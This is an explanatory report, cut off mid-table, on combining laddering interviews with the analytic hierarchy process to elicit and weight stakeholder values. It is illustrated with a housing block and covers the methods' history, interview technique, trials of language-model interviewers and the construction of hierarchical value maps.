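# Eliciting and weighting stakeholder values in design with laddering interviews and the analytic hierarchy process

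## What the two methods do and where they come from

Laddering is an interview method. The interviewer asks why a product feature matters to the respondent, then why that answer matters, and so on until the respondent names something they value for its own sake. The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) turns judgments into numbers. People compare a few considerations two at a time, saying how many times more important one is than the other, and a calculation converts their answers into each consideration's share of the total importance. The psychologist Dennis Hinkle devised laddering in the 1960s, and market researchers later adopted it. The mathematician Thomas Saaty devised the AHP in the 1970s for planners and managers. Both methods come from outside design, but designers can combine them by using the interviews to find the considerations that people then compare.

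### A block of flats

Suppose a housing association has a fixed budget for a block of forty flats and has met some of the future residents. A nurse who works nights wants thick walls. A couple in their seventies want a lift and a bright entrance. A family with two small children want a courtyard they can see from the kitchen, and a man on a low wage wants the lowest possible rent. The budget cannot meet all these requests. To choose between them, the architect needs to know why the residents want these things and how much weight to give each aim. She would learn neither by counting the requests, giving everyone a little, or following her own taste.

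A stakeholder is anyone who uses, pays for, makes or is affected by the thing being designed. The building's stakeholders include the residents, the association that pays for it, the builders, the cleaner and the neighbours who will lose their afternoon sun. An attribute is a concrete feature of the building, such as thick walls. A consequence is what an attribute does for or to a person. For the nurse, the consequence of thick walls is that she sleeps through the day. If the architect asks why the sleep matters, she may answer that she makes fewer mistakes on the ward, and if the architect asks again, that she wants her patients to be able to rely on her. That last answer expresses a value, an end that a person holds important in life. The whole chain of answers, from walls to reliability, is her ladder.

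Two people can make the same request for different reasons. A trumpet player on the floor above may want the same thick walls so that nobody complains when he practises, and his ladder ends in freedom. The old couple's bright entrance and the low-paid tenant's rent are different requests, but both may serve security. When money is short, an architect who knows what a request is for can look for a cheaper way to meet it. She might insulate only one bedroom in the nurse's flat.

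To divide the budget among the values, the architect also needs weights. A weight is a share of total importance, and the weights in a set add up to 1. If the residents give security 0.5, family life 0.3 and privacy 0.2 (invented figures), security counts as much as the other two together. In the AHP, the items whose importance people compare are called criteria.

### Laddering: from the clinic to advertising

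The idea behind laddering comes from George Kelly, an American psychologist who published the two-volume *The Psychology of Personal Constructs* in 1955. Winter's *Personal Construct Psychology* (2026), a review of the theory's standing after seventy years, sets out its main claims. Kelly held that people, rather like scientists, form expectations, test them against events and revise them when they turn out to be wrong. They do this with personal constructs, which are distinctions with two poles, such as exciting versus dull. Each person has their own system of constructs, arranged in a hierarchy. Kelly worked mainly with clinical problems and wanted therapists to understand how their clients saw the world. In his best-known tool, the repertory grid, clients compare people or things in their lives, name the differences, and then rate each person or thing on those differences.

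A grid produces constructs but does not directly show which of them are near the top. Hinkle, Kelly's doctoral student at Ohio State University, found a way to identify those in his 1965 thesis. According to Fay Fransella's *Hinkle's theory of construct implications*, an entry in the Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology, the work began when Hinkle remarked that Kelly had never made clear exactly what a construct was, and Kelly suggested that he sort it out. Hinkle's answer was that the meaning of a construct lies in its implications, which are the constructs that follow from it and those from which it follows.

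To study this, he had each participant compare themselves and two acquaintances until he had ten constructs. For each construct, he asked which pole the participant would rather be described by, and why. The reasons gave him ten more constructs, which were more abstract than the first ten. Finally, he went through the constructs in pairs and asked whether a change on one would probably cause a change on the other.

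Hinkle was working on a theory of when people resist change. He argued that people resist moving from one pole of a construct to the other when they would lose implications by doing so, and that more abstract constructs would therefore be harder to shift. Fransella reports that later research has confirmed one part of this, that the constructs people reach by laddering carry more implications than the ones they started from. This is some evidence that repeating the question leads respondents towards things that are more central to them, rather than just drawing out more words.

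Don Bannister and Miller Mair gave Hinkle's procedure the name laddering in 1968, as Fransella notes in *Laddering*, another entry in the same encyclopaedia. She adds that a ladder usually ends in a statement of values, and that practitioners have used the method mostly in clinical work. A trainer also used it with officers of the Metropolitan Police in London to help them think about their roles, and researchers who studied national identity among Yugoslav students in the 1990s found ladders that led from war versus peace to surviving versus being slaughtered.

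Laddering reached products through marketing. In 1982 Jonathan Gutman published a means-end theory of consumer choice, in which a product's attributes are the means, a person's values are the ends, and consequences link the two in a means-end chain. People learn which attributes bring about the consequences they want, and they want those consequences because of their values. In *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation*, Reynolds and Gutman (1988) explained how to collect these chains by interview. They contrasted this with the usual practice in market research at the time, which was to sort the public into broad types by survey and aim an advertisement at one type. The stockbroker Merrill Lynch, for example, used a solitary bull to appeal to achievers. Reynolds and Gutman thought this gave a firm only half of what it needed, because the firm learned what a group of customers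 valued in general but not how the product connected with those values.

Their example of a connection comes from one woman in a study of salty snacks. She distinguished flavoured chips from other kinds by their strong taste, which made her eat less of them. Eating less kept her from getting fat, which gave her a better figure and so helped her self-esteem. Reynolds and Gutman wanted such material for positioning, which in marketing means establishing how buyers see a brand compared with its rivals. They advised firms to build advertising around the higher steps of a ladder and their personal meaning, and to put less weight on the attribute at the bottom. A firm can therefore use the snack ladder without changing the snack, but the architect has to turn what she learns about the nurse into walls, doors and spending.

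Laddering spread quickly. By 1988 Reynolds and Gutman listed numerous applications and complained that marketing people used the word "laddering" for almost any in-depth interview. Bell (2004), in *Marketing*, describes their article as the most detailed account of the laddering interview and observes that the consumer literature often cites Kelly and never cites Hinkle. The marketers kept Hinkle's question but dropped his theory of resistance to change, and they replaced his open network of implications with an ordered sequence from attributes through consequences to values. Designers inherited this version. Cockton (2008), in *Designing worth*, for instance, proposed that designers of interactive products adapt the ladders of advertising and marketing to connect what they make with what people want from it.

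### The analytic hierarchy process: from arms talks to priorities

The AHP grew out of Saaty's work in the 1960s for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the part of the US State Department that conducted arms negotiations with the Soviet Union. In *A Personal View of the Development of the AHP*, his wife Rozann Saaty (2017) recalls that the negotiators had to decide how many Soviet weapons of one kind were equal to how many American weapons of another, and that lawyers settled such questions with little help from the scientists. Saaty headed a research team that included three Nobel laureates, but by the time the team had modelled a situation, the talks had moved on. He concluded that most decisions depend mainly on intangibles and emotions, which nobody had a way to measure.

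This is a family memoir by someone who helped develop software for the method, so it is not a detached history. However, INFORMS (2017), the professional society for operations research, gives the same origin in its obituary of Saaty. Rozann Saaty bases her account of the method's first appearance on a typescript report that Thomas Saaty wrote in the early 1970s as a consultant to the Logistics Management Institute, a think tank that worked for the Navy. His task was to rank the Navy's war materiel, from toilet seats to tanks, by how essential it was. In an appendix, he compared items in pairs, derived priorities from the comparisons, and combined them by weighting and adding, though he did not use the word "hierarchy" there.

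*Hierarchies and Priorities*, the opening chapter of Saaty's book on the AHP, also traces the method to a contingency-planning problem of 1972. A later application, on the future of the Sudan, produced a set of priorities and an investment plan for projects there. Saaty argues that over thousands of years people developed money into a common measure for goods and services, which gave economics much of its structure, but that social values have no such measure. He wanted a way to scale them so that people could use their own judgment, day to day, to trade off money against things like health, happiness and the quality of the environment. Weighing rent against quiet in the block of flats is a small example of this problem.

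Saaty (1977), *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures*, was the first full account of the AHP in a scholarly journal. Saaty defines the problem as deriving weights, which he calls priorities, for a set of activities according to their importance. He says a decision maker can use the weights to divide a resource among the activities in proportion, or can simply carry out the most important ones. His first book on the AHP followed in 1980. Cooper (2017), in *The Magic of the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP)*, thinks the method became popular because Saaty started by asking how ordinary people weigh things up and express the strength of their judgments, a story Cooper often heard from Saaty in person. Cooper is an enthusiast, but he cites a 2008 review by Jyrki Wallenius and colleagues that found the AHP and an extension of it to be the most widely published method for decisions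 with several criteria.

### Why a designer might want both

Value sensitive design, an approach that Batya Friedman and colleagues have developed since the 1990s, gave designers a reason to care about such methods. Friedman argues that designers should account for the values of the people a technology affects from the start of the technical work. Designers do this through three kinds of investigation, moving back and forth among them. In the conceptual investigation, they work out whom the design will affect and which values are at stake. In the empirical investigation, they study those people, including those who never use the design, such as the neighbours who lose their sunlight. In the technical investigation, they examine how particular features support or hinder the values. Philosophers have disputed how far such a study can establish what a designer ought to do, but the approach clearly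 requires designers to find out what people value. Friedman leaves the choice of technique open.

Finding out what stakeholders value is hard. A designer who starts from her own list of values may leave some out. People also struggle to talk about values in the abstract, and what they say may not hold in a particular case. An elderly tenant might rank privacy first on a questionnaire and still welcome a bathroom sensor that calls for help if she falls. Laddering suits this problem because the interview starts with something concrete, such as a sensor or a wall, and the respondent reaches the value through her own reasoning.

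Respondents in a laddering interview do not give weights to their values. Reynolds and Gutman summarise a set of interviews by counting how often respondents connect one element with another, and they draw the most common connections as a diagram. The count shows how widespread a line of thought is, but not how much it matters to the people who share it. Suppose thirty of the forty households link the bright entrance to security, and five link thick walls to being reliable at work. Those five might give up the courtyard, the balcony and the lift to be able to sleep during the day, while the thirty might regard the entrance as a pleasant extra.

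The AHP has the opposite gap, since it weights factors but has no procedure for eliciting them. Saaty (1990), in *How to make a decision*, calls choosing the factors "perhaps the most creative task" in a decision, and says that the AHP arranges them "once selected". He advises including enough detail to represent the problem, considering its surroundings and identifying the participants. These are reminders for whoever draws up the list, and the comparisons begin only when the list is ready. *Hierarchies and Priorities* also assumes that people specify all the alternatives in advance.

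In a later paper, also titled *How To Make A Decision*, Saaty describes helping a county hospital in western Pennsylvania choose how to care for terminally ill patients. The options were care in the hospital, care at home with the hospital for emergencies only, and a mixture of the two with visiting nurses. Saaty and representatives of the hospital's planning association worked out the criteria over several hours. For benefits, they compared the interests of the patient, the institution and society, which received weights of 0.64, 0.26 and 0.11. For costs, they gave the patient no separate entry, reasoning that patients and families could count as part of the community. That may have been sensible, but planners drew up both lists. A widow who had nursed her husband at home might have drawn up different ones, and the AHP could have weighted those too.

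Laddering interviews with patients and families could have produced such a list, and interviews with residents could produce one for the flats. The residents could then make the AHP's comparisons themselves to weight each entry. The designer still has work to do between the interviews and the comparisons. "I want my patients to be able to rely on me" is a good answer to a laddering question, but the man who asked for low rent would not know how to say how many times more important it was than his own concern.

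## Conducting a laddering interview

The architect needs ladders from her residents before anyone can weigh their values. Much of Reynolds and Gutman's 1988 article consists of instructions for interviewers, and recent studies still follow the same order. The respondent names differences between products and says which side of each difference they prefer. A few of these preferences become the starting points for the "why" questions. Most of the article's examples concern wine coolers, bottled drinks made of wine and fruit juice.

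Because the questions become personal, the interviewer first has to put the respondent at ease. Reynolds and Gutman advise saying that there are no right or wrong answers, and warning that many questions may seem obvious or even stupid, which the interviewer can blame on the method. The interviewer should then show interest but not approval or surprise, because respondents adjust their answers to these reactions. The interviewer also has to recognise whether each answer is an attribute, a consequence or a value, because that determines what to ask next.

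### Getting people to name differences

An interviewer can begin in three ways. The first, sorting in threes, comes from Kelly's repertory grid. The interviewer shows three products and asks for an important way in which two of them are alike and differ from the third. Reynolds and Gutman explain the task to respondents with a Lincoln Continental, a Mustang and a Cadillac, which can be grouped by maker (Ford makes the first two and General Motors the third) or by size. The architect could do the same with photographs of three entrance halls.

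The second way is to ask about preferences. Respondents rank the brands and say why they prefer their favourite to their second choice. The interviewer can also ask why they seldom use something they like. In a study of snack chips, this question led people to talk about how they tried to control their snacking. It might be equally useful to ask a resident who loves balconies why she never sits on hers.

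The third way is to ask people to compare options for a specific occasion. When one team asked people to sort convenience restaurants three at a time, they named differences such as hamburgers versus chicken, and asking why these mattered produced nothing useful. The team then asked when and with whom people went to such places, and repeated the sorting for specific settings. For example, a mother might imagine that she has been shopping with her young children and wants to stop for lunch on the way home. Reynolds and Gutman recommend using at least two of the three ways in each interview to avoid missing anything important.

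In *Methodological considerations on the means-end chain analysis revisited*, Kilwinger and van Dam (2021) asked 31 Ugandan farmers where they got their banana plants. Each farmer imagined preparing for the coming planting season and then sorted nine sets of three sources, which included a laboratory, a neighbour and the farmer's own land. Kilwinger and van Dam warn against reading too much into what people leave out. If one group of farmers connects low pesticide use with health and another does not, the second group may care less about health, may not know that pesticides can harm it, or may be organic farmers, for whom pesticides never come up. Similarly, a resident who never mentions fire safety may assume that the building will have it.

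The respondent has to name both poles of each difference, because the opposite of "bright" could be "gloomy" or "cosy". The pole they prefer becomes the bottom of the ladder. Sometimes a respondent cannot choose between the poles, perhaps because a ground-floor flat feels exposed to burglars and a top-floor flat means stairs. Fransella, in the Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology, mentions a variant for such cases, which the psychologist Robert Neimeyer called dialectical laddering.

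Respondents can usually name only 10 to 12 differences for a type of product, but there is still not enough time to ladder them all. Reynolds and Gutman allow the interviewer to choose which to ladder, based on knowledge of the product or the purpose of the study. Alternatively, the respondent rates the importance of every difference on a card, and the interviewer ladders those with the highest ratings. A firm with a question about its labels has good reason to make the choice itself. An architect who wants to know what residents value should use the card, because choosing for them would reintroduce her own list of what matters.

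### From one answer to the next

The basic question is "Why is that important to you?", and the interviewer puts it to each answer in turn. In one of Reynolds and Gutman's transcripts, a respondent tended to drink wine coolers at weekend parties with friends, because they were filling and contained less alcohol than a mixed drink. The interviewer asked what the benefit of less alcohol was among friends, and the respondent had never thought about it. So the interviewer asked about the last such party. It had been the previous weekend, and the respondent had expected a long night and had not wanted to get "wasted". Asked why not, the respondent talked about chatting with friends and meeting new people, and about the fear of looking foolish and not getting another invitation. The ladder that Reynolds and Gutman drew from this reads from the bottom up:

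| Level | Step on the ladder | What the respondent said, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Sense of belonging | It is important to be part of the group |
| Consequence | Socialise | I like to talk to friends and make new ones |
| Consequence | Avoid getting drunk | I knew it would be a long night |
| Attribute | Less alcohol, filling | I drink fewer, and more slowly |

The summary is fair, but it leaves out the fear of not being invited again, which a designer might have found the most useful part of the conversation, so the recording is worth keeping as well as the ladder. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (Määttä, Arif and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to do this in a laddering study with programmers. The interviewer will summarise the answers in writing during the conversation and check them against the audio afterwards.

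### When the respondent gets stuck

People get stuck mainly because they have never thought about why they prefer something or because they have reached a subject they would rather not discuss. Reynolds and Gutman describe several ways to continue. The first is to move from the general to a particular occasion, as in the question about last weekend's party.

Another technique is to ask the respondent to imagine that the thing is absent. A man who liked a wine cooler after work could say only that he enjoyed it. The interviewer asked what he would drink if he had none, and he said probably a light beer. But he found it hard to stop once he started on beer, and then he fell asleep early and missed the chance to talk to his wife after the children had gone to bed. His ladder ended in the value of a good family life. The architect could ask the old couple what they would do if the lift were out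 of order for a day.

In negative laddering, the interviewer asks why the respondent does not do something. One respondent always bought the 12-ounce bottle out of habit. Asked why not the 16-ounce one, the respondent said that it got warm before it was finished and had to be poured out, which wasted money, and that they were in charge of the family budget. The ladder ended in responsibility to the family.

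The interviewer can also ask about an earlier time in the respondent's life. One woman did not know why she ordered coolers in bars. She remembered drinking beer at college because there was little else, but now she went out with people from work and wanted to look as sophisticated as they did. Residents could similarly compare their present home with the one they grew up in.

Asking about other people is riskier. One respondent drank coolers at friends' houses only because they were there and had no further reason to give, so the interviewer asked why the friends served them. The respondent said the friends wanted to impress their guests, and the ladder ended in self-esteem. Reynolds and Gutman treat this as a way to reach motives that people find hard to put into words, and it may be. However, the self-esteem in that ladder belongs to the friends, so a designer who counted it as the respondent's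 own value would be guessing.

The interviewer can also say nothing, or repeat an answer back and ask what the respondent meant by it. One respondent liked the bubbles in a cooler but saw no benefit in them and had no particular reason for liking them. After a silence, the respondent said that they made the drink crisp and refreshing, and then that it was a pick-me-up after mowing the lawn. When the interviewer asked what a pick-me-up was, the respondent described a reward for finishing a disagreeable chore. The transcript doesn't show whether the silence gave the respondent time to find a real reason or was awkward enough to make the respondent come up with one.

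If none of this works, Reynolds and Gutman recommend starting another ladder and returning later. They expect an interview to take 60 to 75 minutes. About three-quarters of respondents typically produce two or three ladders, and the rest cannot get beyond one. Forty households would therefore take 40 to 50 hours to interview and produce about 70 to 100 ladders.

### Interviews and questionnaires

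The procedure described so far is soft laddering. In hard laddering, respondents fill in a paper form or computer questionnaire that requires each answer to be more abstract than the last. The distinction comes from a 1995 article by Klaus Grunert and Suzanne Grunert.

Kaciak, Cullen and Sagan (2010), in *The quality of ladders generated by abbreviated hard laddering*, describe a typical form. The respondent writes down the most important attribute of a product, then up to three consequences of it, then up to three reasons why each consequence matters. The respondent then does the same for two more attributes, so the form has 39 steps and room for 27 ladders. The 421 smokers who filled it in about cigarettes produced 1,828 ladders, an average of just over four each.

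Because most of the boxes stayed empty, Kaciak and colleagues calculated how many they could remove. They called a ladder prominent if at least 5 per cent of respondents had produced it. Seven of the 27 ladder positions held 88 per cent of the prominent ladders, and twelve held 98 per cent. The 5 per cent threshold suits a cigarette company, but it would exclude a ladder produced only by the night nurse, whose household was one of forty.

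The main argument for hard laddering is that it takes less labor. Soft laddering needs skilled interviewers and many hours of analysis, so it rarely reaches a large representative sample. The *User guide to means end chain analysis* from CGIAR, an international agricultural research partnership, puts the requirement for a soft study at about forty interviews. Kilwinger and van Dam cite a recommendation to use soft laddering for exploratory work with fewer than fifty people. Hard laddering uses forms, which can go to hundreds of people. The CGIAR guide adds that forms capture fewer of the respondents' own categories. This matters a good deal to a designer who does not yet know what people care about.

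Forms and interviews also put different pressures on respondents. On a form, people have to sort their thoughts into levels without help, and nobody can ask what they meant. In an interview, they have to keep answering while someone waits. In *Laddering in the practice of marketing research*, Veludo-de-Oliveira, Ikeda and Campomar report that the Grunerts advise soft laddering when respondents know either very little or a great deal about the product. They also report the Grunerts' view that forms reduce the interviewer's influence when the subject is already well understood.

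Few studies have compared laddering interviews and questionnaires directly. In *A comparison of three laddering techniques*, Russell, Busson and colleagues (2004) asked mothers how they chose breakfast for their children, using interviews with 49 of them, a paper questionnaire with 46 and a computer questionnaire with 45. Leaving values aside, the questionnaires produced more ladders than the interviews, while the interviews produced more links between levels. Russell and colleagues think this is because people have to recall their reasons in an interview but only have to recognise them in a questionnaire. They also found the diagram from the interviews hard to interpret, and they doubt that soft laddering suits someone who wants a concise picture of a complicated decision. Mothers in all three groups mentioned similar things, so the choice of method may matter less to a designer who mainly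 wants a list of considerations than to one who wants to know how those considerations connect.

Phillips and Reynolds (2009), in *A hard look at hard laddering*, reviewed studies that had used soft or hard laddering to test whether people's reasons form levels, and had reached conflicting conclusions. After reanalysing and reclassifying the answers, they judged that the conflict seemed to come from studies that broke the method's assumptions. According to earlier work by Reynolds, the method assumes that respondents answer spontaneously, and a form interferes with this. Reynolds helped to invent soft laddering, so he is not a neutral judge, but he and Phillips also asked for more work to validate both versions. Kaciak and colleagues reply that a long interview has its own biases, and that the answers may get worse towards the end.

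For the flats, forty households are few enough to interview. If the association later wanted to know how common these households' reasons were among thousands of tenants, it could build a form from the interview answers.

### How interviews go wrong

The simplest mistake is to suggest the answer. If the interviewer asks "Does the bright entrance make you feel safer?", many respondents will say yes, and security will look like a widely held value. Asking "Why does the bright entrance matter to you?" lets respondents answer in their own words. Some questions in Reynolds and Gutman's transcripts are also mildly loaded, since asking for "the benefit" of a feature presumes that it has one.

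Even a neutral question can produce an invented reason, because the repeated "why" implies that a reason exists and people like to appear sensible. *Discussing Laddering Application by the Means-End Chain Theory* (Veludo-de-Oliveira, Ikeda and Campomar, 2006) reports a common criticism that respondents start looking for arguments to justify their behaviour. It also reports the Grunerts' concern that people who know little about a product will make up new associations to satisfy the interviewer. This concern is hard to reconcile with the Grunerts' own advice to interview such people, though a good interviewer can presumably tell when to stop, which isn't possible with a form.

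Asking for a real example helps, because a specific event, such as last weekend's party, is harder to invent than a general principle. Showing people their finished ladders also helps. Määttä and colleagues plan to have interviewees rank their own chains at the end, when they can also correct the interviewer's misunderstandings. Interviewees are less likely to correct a reason that they made up earlier in the interview and now believe.

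The last mistake is to push too far. As a ladder approaches a person's values, respondents may repeat themselves, say that they do not know, fall silent or become irritated with the interviewer. Reynolds and Gutman treat these reactions as obstacles that may signal the most informative material. They recommend that the interviewer stay silent when respondents are uncomfortable with what they are learning about themselves. But a resident may know exactly why she wants a second lock on her door and not want to tell the architect. The architect can write down "feel safe at home" and stop asking, especially because the resident, unlike a wine cooler drinker, depends on the project for her home and may feel unable to refuse. In their article on marketing practice, Veludo-de-Oliveira and colleagues advise interviewers to respect people's limits and promise them confidentiality.

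For sensitive subjects, Reynolds and Gutman suggest asking about other people or coming back to the point later. They also mention a third option, which they call the most dangerous, in which the interviewer reveals a relevant personal fact, "typically fabricated", so that the respondent feels less inhibited by comparison. The second article by Veludo-de-Oliveira and colleagues repeats this advice as a way to build rapport but leaves out the word "fabricated", so its readers would not learn that the interviewer usually makes the fact up.

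This technique is unsuitable for eliciting values, whatever its place in advertising research. The respondent reveals something private in response to a confidence that the interviewer made up, so she has not agreed to the real exchange. The story can also bias her answers. If the architect pretends that a burglar once broke into her own flat, she signals to the nurse which kind of answer would be welcome, and a ladder that ends in security may then reflect the story. A true story would bias the nurse in the same way, though it would not deceive her. Residents also talk to one another, and if they found out about the deception, they would have little reason to trust anything the architect did with their answers.

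### Interviews by language models

Researchers have also tried to cut costs by using a language model as the interviewer. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues, 2024) reports a small experiment in which either a fellow student or GPT-4 interviewed students about politics, in ordinary in-depth interviews without ladders. Research assistants counted an average of 72 breaches of the interviewing rules per interview in the five AI interviews and 64 in the six human ones. Human interviewers accounted for three-quarters of the cases of suggesting an answer. The model sometimes praised answers, and it accounted for 88 per cent of the failures to follow up a surprising or unclear one. Laddering consists mostly of following up, so these failures would be a serious weakness in a laddering interview. However, the model dates from early 2024, and it had followed up properly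 in earlier trials with slightly different instructions.

Other researchers have since built interviewers specifically for laddering. One of them, LadderChat, asks people about smartwatches. *LadderTeam* (Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell, 2026) presents a system that interviews people about draft software screens. It starts from a vague remark such as "Something feels off" and uses a multiple-choice question to establish what the remark refers to. One model then asks the questions while a second scores each exchange and can suggest a different approach. Ordinary program code, not a model, decides whether the chain is complete.

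LadderTeam uses the words attribute, consequence and value, but its "value" is a concrete requirement that a software team can implement, such as adding a patient's weight to a table. In this report's terms, that is an attribute. LadderTeam leads people from a complaint to a feature, whereas Reynolds and Gutman led them from a feature to what they cared about. LadderTeam's results therefore provide evidence about whether a model can keep probing, but almost none about whether it can find out what people value.

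For the main test, Aithal and colleagues wrote scripts for two simulated users, one reluctant and one terse. If the interviewer asked a generic question, the user repeated an unhelpful answer. If the interviewer ignored something new the user had just said, the user went back to being dismissive. Only a question that built on the user's own words moved the script towards an answer the researchers had fixed in advance. Four language models each interviewed both users on three design problems with three styles of questioning, and repeated each combination three times, for a total of 216 interviews.

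The chain converged in 99.1 per cent of the interviews, meaning that they came to a natural end. The interviewer obtained the answer at the end of the script in only 81.0 per cent, with a rate of 86.1 per cent for the reluctant user and 75.9 per cent for the terse one. So at least 39 interviews ended normally, with a chain that looked complete, but never reached the final answer. Usually the interviewer had stopped too early, mistaking a step in the middle of the chain for the top. In the block of flats, this would mean recording "I sleep through the day" as the nurse's value and never hearing about her patients. The mistake is easier to make with terse users, because a short answer can sound final. Human interviewers can make it too, and with real respondents they have no script that would reveal it.

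GPT-5.5 had the opposite fault. It reached the expected answer every time in some conditions, but Aithal and colleagues attribute this to aggressive, repetitive questioning. A scripted respondent can be questioned this way indefinitely, but a tired resident would end the conversation or say whatever seemed likely to end it.

The main limit of testing on simulated people is that each script contains a true final answer, and the interviewer succeeds by extracting it. A real respondent may have no such answer ready, may make one up to be polite, or may have one and be entitled to keep it private. The simulated users could do none of these things, so a system could score perfectly and still be bad at recognising an invented reason or a refusal. The main test also included no human interviewers, so the 81 per cent result does not show whether the models did better or worse than a trained person.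 To find out, researchers would have to give real respondents either a model or a trained human interviewer, then ask them whether the ladders were right and whether they had felt free to stop.

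## Building a value map from the ladders

After the interviews, the architect has dozens of ladders in her residents' own words. To see what they have in common, she reduces the wording to a set of codes, counts how often one code leads to another, and draws the most frequent links as a diagram, which market researchers call a hierarchical value map. Reynolds and Gutman illustrate the procedure with invented data on wine coolers, with one ladder for each of 67 imaginary respondents. They list all the ladders at the end of their article, so a reader can check the finished map against them.

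### Coding the answers

The analyst reads all the ladders, classifies each answer as an attribute, consequence or value, and groups answers with the same meaning under one numbered code. The wine-cooler data have 23 codes. Seven are attributes, such as carbonation (1) and crisp (2), and twelve are consequences, such as refreshing (10) and reward (16). The other four are the values of accomplishment, family, belonging and self-esteem. Each ladder becomes a row of numbers. Respondent 6's ladder, for example, is 2-10-12-16-18-22, which stands for crisp, refreshing, thirst-quenching, reward, impress others and belonging.

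It is hard to decide how broad the codes should be. Reynolds and Gutman use a single code, avoiding the negatives of alcohol, for not getting too tired, not getting too drunk, not saying dumb things and not getting numb. With four separate codes, probably none of the links would have been frequent enough to appear on the map. But codes that are too broad hide differences in what people meant. If the architect put both "I sleep through the day" and "the baby doesn't wake up" under the code "quiet", thick walls would have a strong link to quiet, but she would no longer see that the nurse needs it at noon and the baby at seven in the evening.

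Kilwinger and van Dam distinguish coding from condensing, which analysts often confuse. Coding groups different wordings of one idea, such as "a higher yield" and "more production", while condensing groups different ideas under a more general heading. Some Ugandan farmers in their study preferred traditional banana varieties and others preferred improved ones. When the researchers condensed both preferences into "type of variety", their map gained two links, which showed that farmers used the type of variety to judge disease resistance and how well a plant would adapt to its surroundings. But the map no longer showed that farmers liked traditional varieties for their taste and long life, and improved ones for their big bunches. An architect who condensed "ground floor" and "top floor" into "floor level" would learn that the floor matters to people but not which floor they want.

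Since so much depends on the codes, more than one person should assign them. Pieters, Baumgartner and Allen (1995) describe a typical check in *A means-end chain approach to consumer goal structures*. They asked 51 American marketing students to write down why they might want to lose weight and why each reason mattered. Three judges each coded about two-thirds of the forms, using 12 codes. The judges agreed 86 per cent of the time and settled the other cases by discussion. Choosing at random among 12 equally likely codes would produce agreement about 8 per cent of the time, so 86 per cent is a good result. However, agreement shows only that the judges understood the codes in the same way, and they could still have misread the same student. The architect can guard against this by showing residents the codes she gave their answers.

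### Counting the links

A ladder contains direct links between neighbouring steps and indirect links between steps further apart. One of Reynolds and Gutman's examples runs from filling to consuming less, to avoiding the negatives of alcohol, to being able to socialise, to belonging. It has four direct links and six indirect ones, such as filling to belonging. In general, a ladder with *n* steps has *n* − 1 direct links and (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2 indirect ones.

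The implication matrix is a table with a row and a column for every code. Each cell holds the number of times the row's code leads to the column's code. Reynolds and Gutman write both counts in one figure, with direct links before the point and indirect links after it. The cell for carbonation and thirst-quenching contains 4.06, which is not a decimal. It means that four ladders go straight from carbonation to thirst-quenching and six get there by way of another step. (The article's explanation of this cell mentions two people instead of six, but the list of ladders contains six.)

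Analysts count indirect links because people can connect the same two ideas for different reasons. Suppose nine residents connect the courtyard with family life, three because they can watch the children, three because they can eat outside and three because the grandparents can visit. Only three people give each reason, so a map of direct links alone might leave out all three, although nine people made the connection.

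### Drawing the map

A map of every link would be unreadable, so the analyst chooses a cutoff, the smallest count needed for a link to be drawn. Reynolds and Gutman usually try several cutoffs, from 3 to 5 for a sample of 50 to 60 people, and keep the one that gives the most informative and stable map. For the wine coolers, they use 4.

They start in the first row of the matrix and look for the first cell that reaches the cutoff. In the carbonation row, this is refreshing, with 10 direct links. They then go to the row for refreshing, find thirst-quenching, and continue in the same way until they reach a value. The result is a means-end chain:

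| From | To | Cell in the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Carbonation | Refreshing | 10.00 |
| Refreshing | Thirst-quenching | 10.00 |
| Thirst-quenching | Reward | 14.00 |
| Reward | Impress others | 11.00 |
| Impress others | Belonging | 10.00 |

Next they go back through the same rows to look for branches. Reward also leads directly to accomplishment (8 links), and impressing others leads directly to self-esteem (9). Then they do the same for crisp, expensive and the other attributes until they have used every row.

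Drawing the map takes some judgment. Carbonation leads directly to thirst-quenching four times, which is enough for a line, but Reynolds and Gutman leave the line out because the path through refreshing already connects the two. They do draw a line from the fancy label to looking more feminine, because two ladders make that link directly and two more make it indirectly. Counting only direct links would have left that line out. Apart from the cutoff, their main rule is to avoid crossing lines "at all costs", which makes the map easier to read but isn't based on what respondents said.

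The finished map accounts for 94.5 per cent of the direct and indirect links in the 67 ladders. Nine ladders stopped before they reached a value. Of the others, 20 ended in belonging, 15 in self-esteem, 14 in accomplishment and 9 in family. Reynolds and Gutman invented these data to illustrate the method, and a map of real interviews would probably account for less. They say that a cutoff of 4 typically captures up to two-thirds of the links from 50 people with 125 ladders.

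### A chain that nobody gave

The chain above connects carbonation to belonging, but none of the 67 respondents said they like the bubbles in a wine cooler because the bubbles ultimately help them belong. Of the fifteen ladders that start from carbonation, six end in accomplishment, four end in self-esteem, and five never reach a value, so the cell for carbonation and belonging in the implication matrix is empty.

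The chain appears because the matrix records pairs of codes but not who made them. Ten people went from carbonation to refreshing and ten went from impressing others to belonging, but they were different people, so the chain joins the beginning of one group's reasoning to the end of another's. Of the ten who ended in belonging, four had started from crispness, five from price and one from the label. Reynolds and Gutman use "ladder" for one person's answers and "chain" for a sequence assembled from the matrix. They point out that a chain can emerge without any individual having given it, but don't mention that this happened in their own worked example.

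The figure of 94.5 per cent measures how many of the respondents' links appear on the map, but a map could include every link and still contain many paths that nobody followed. Before relying on each chain, the analyst can look up the cell for its bottom and top, and then look for the chain in the original ladders.

A weak connection in the map may not matter much to an advertiser. Reynolds and Gutman suggest that one such connection, between less alcohol and belonging, might be an opportunity for a campaign to strengthen it, as a low-alcohol beer called L.A. had tried to do. An architect can't use a missing connection this way. If her map runs from the bright entrance through meeting neighbours to family life, but no interviewee linked all three, she might spend money on the entrance to support family life when it doesn't serve that value for anyone.

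### How much the analyst's choices matter

The cutoff has a large effect, and so does the way the analyst counts repeated links. When one person makes the same link in several ladders, the analyst can count every mention or count the person once. This choice doesn't arise in the wine cooler example, where each person has only one ladder. Kilwinger and van Dam tried both methods on their interviews with 31 farmers, who produced an average of 16 ladders each. Coding produced 88 codes and 420 different direct links. The table shows how many different links remain at each cutoff, alongside the figures from the weight-loss study.

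| Cutoff | Weight loss, 51 students | Banana plants, 31 farmers, per mention | Banana plants, 31 farmers, per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all links) | 49 | 420 | 420 |
| 2 | 32 | 222 | 168 |
| 3 | 23 | 144 | 90 |
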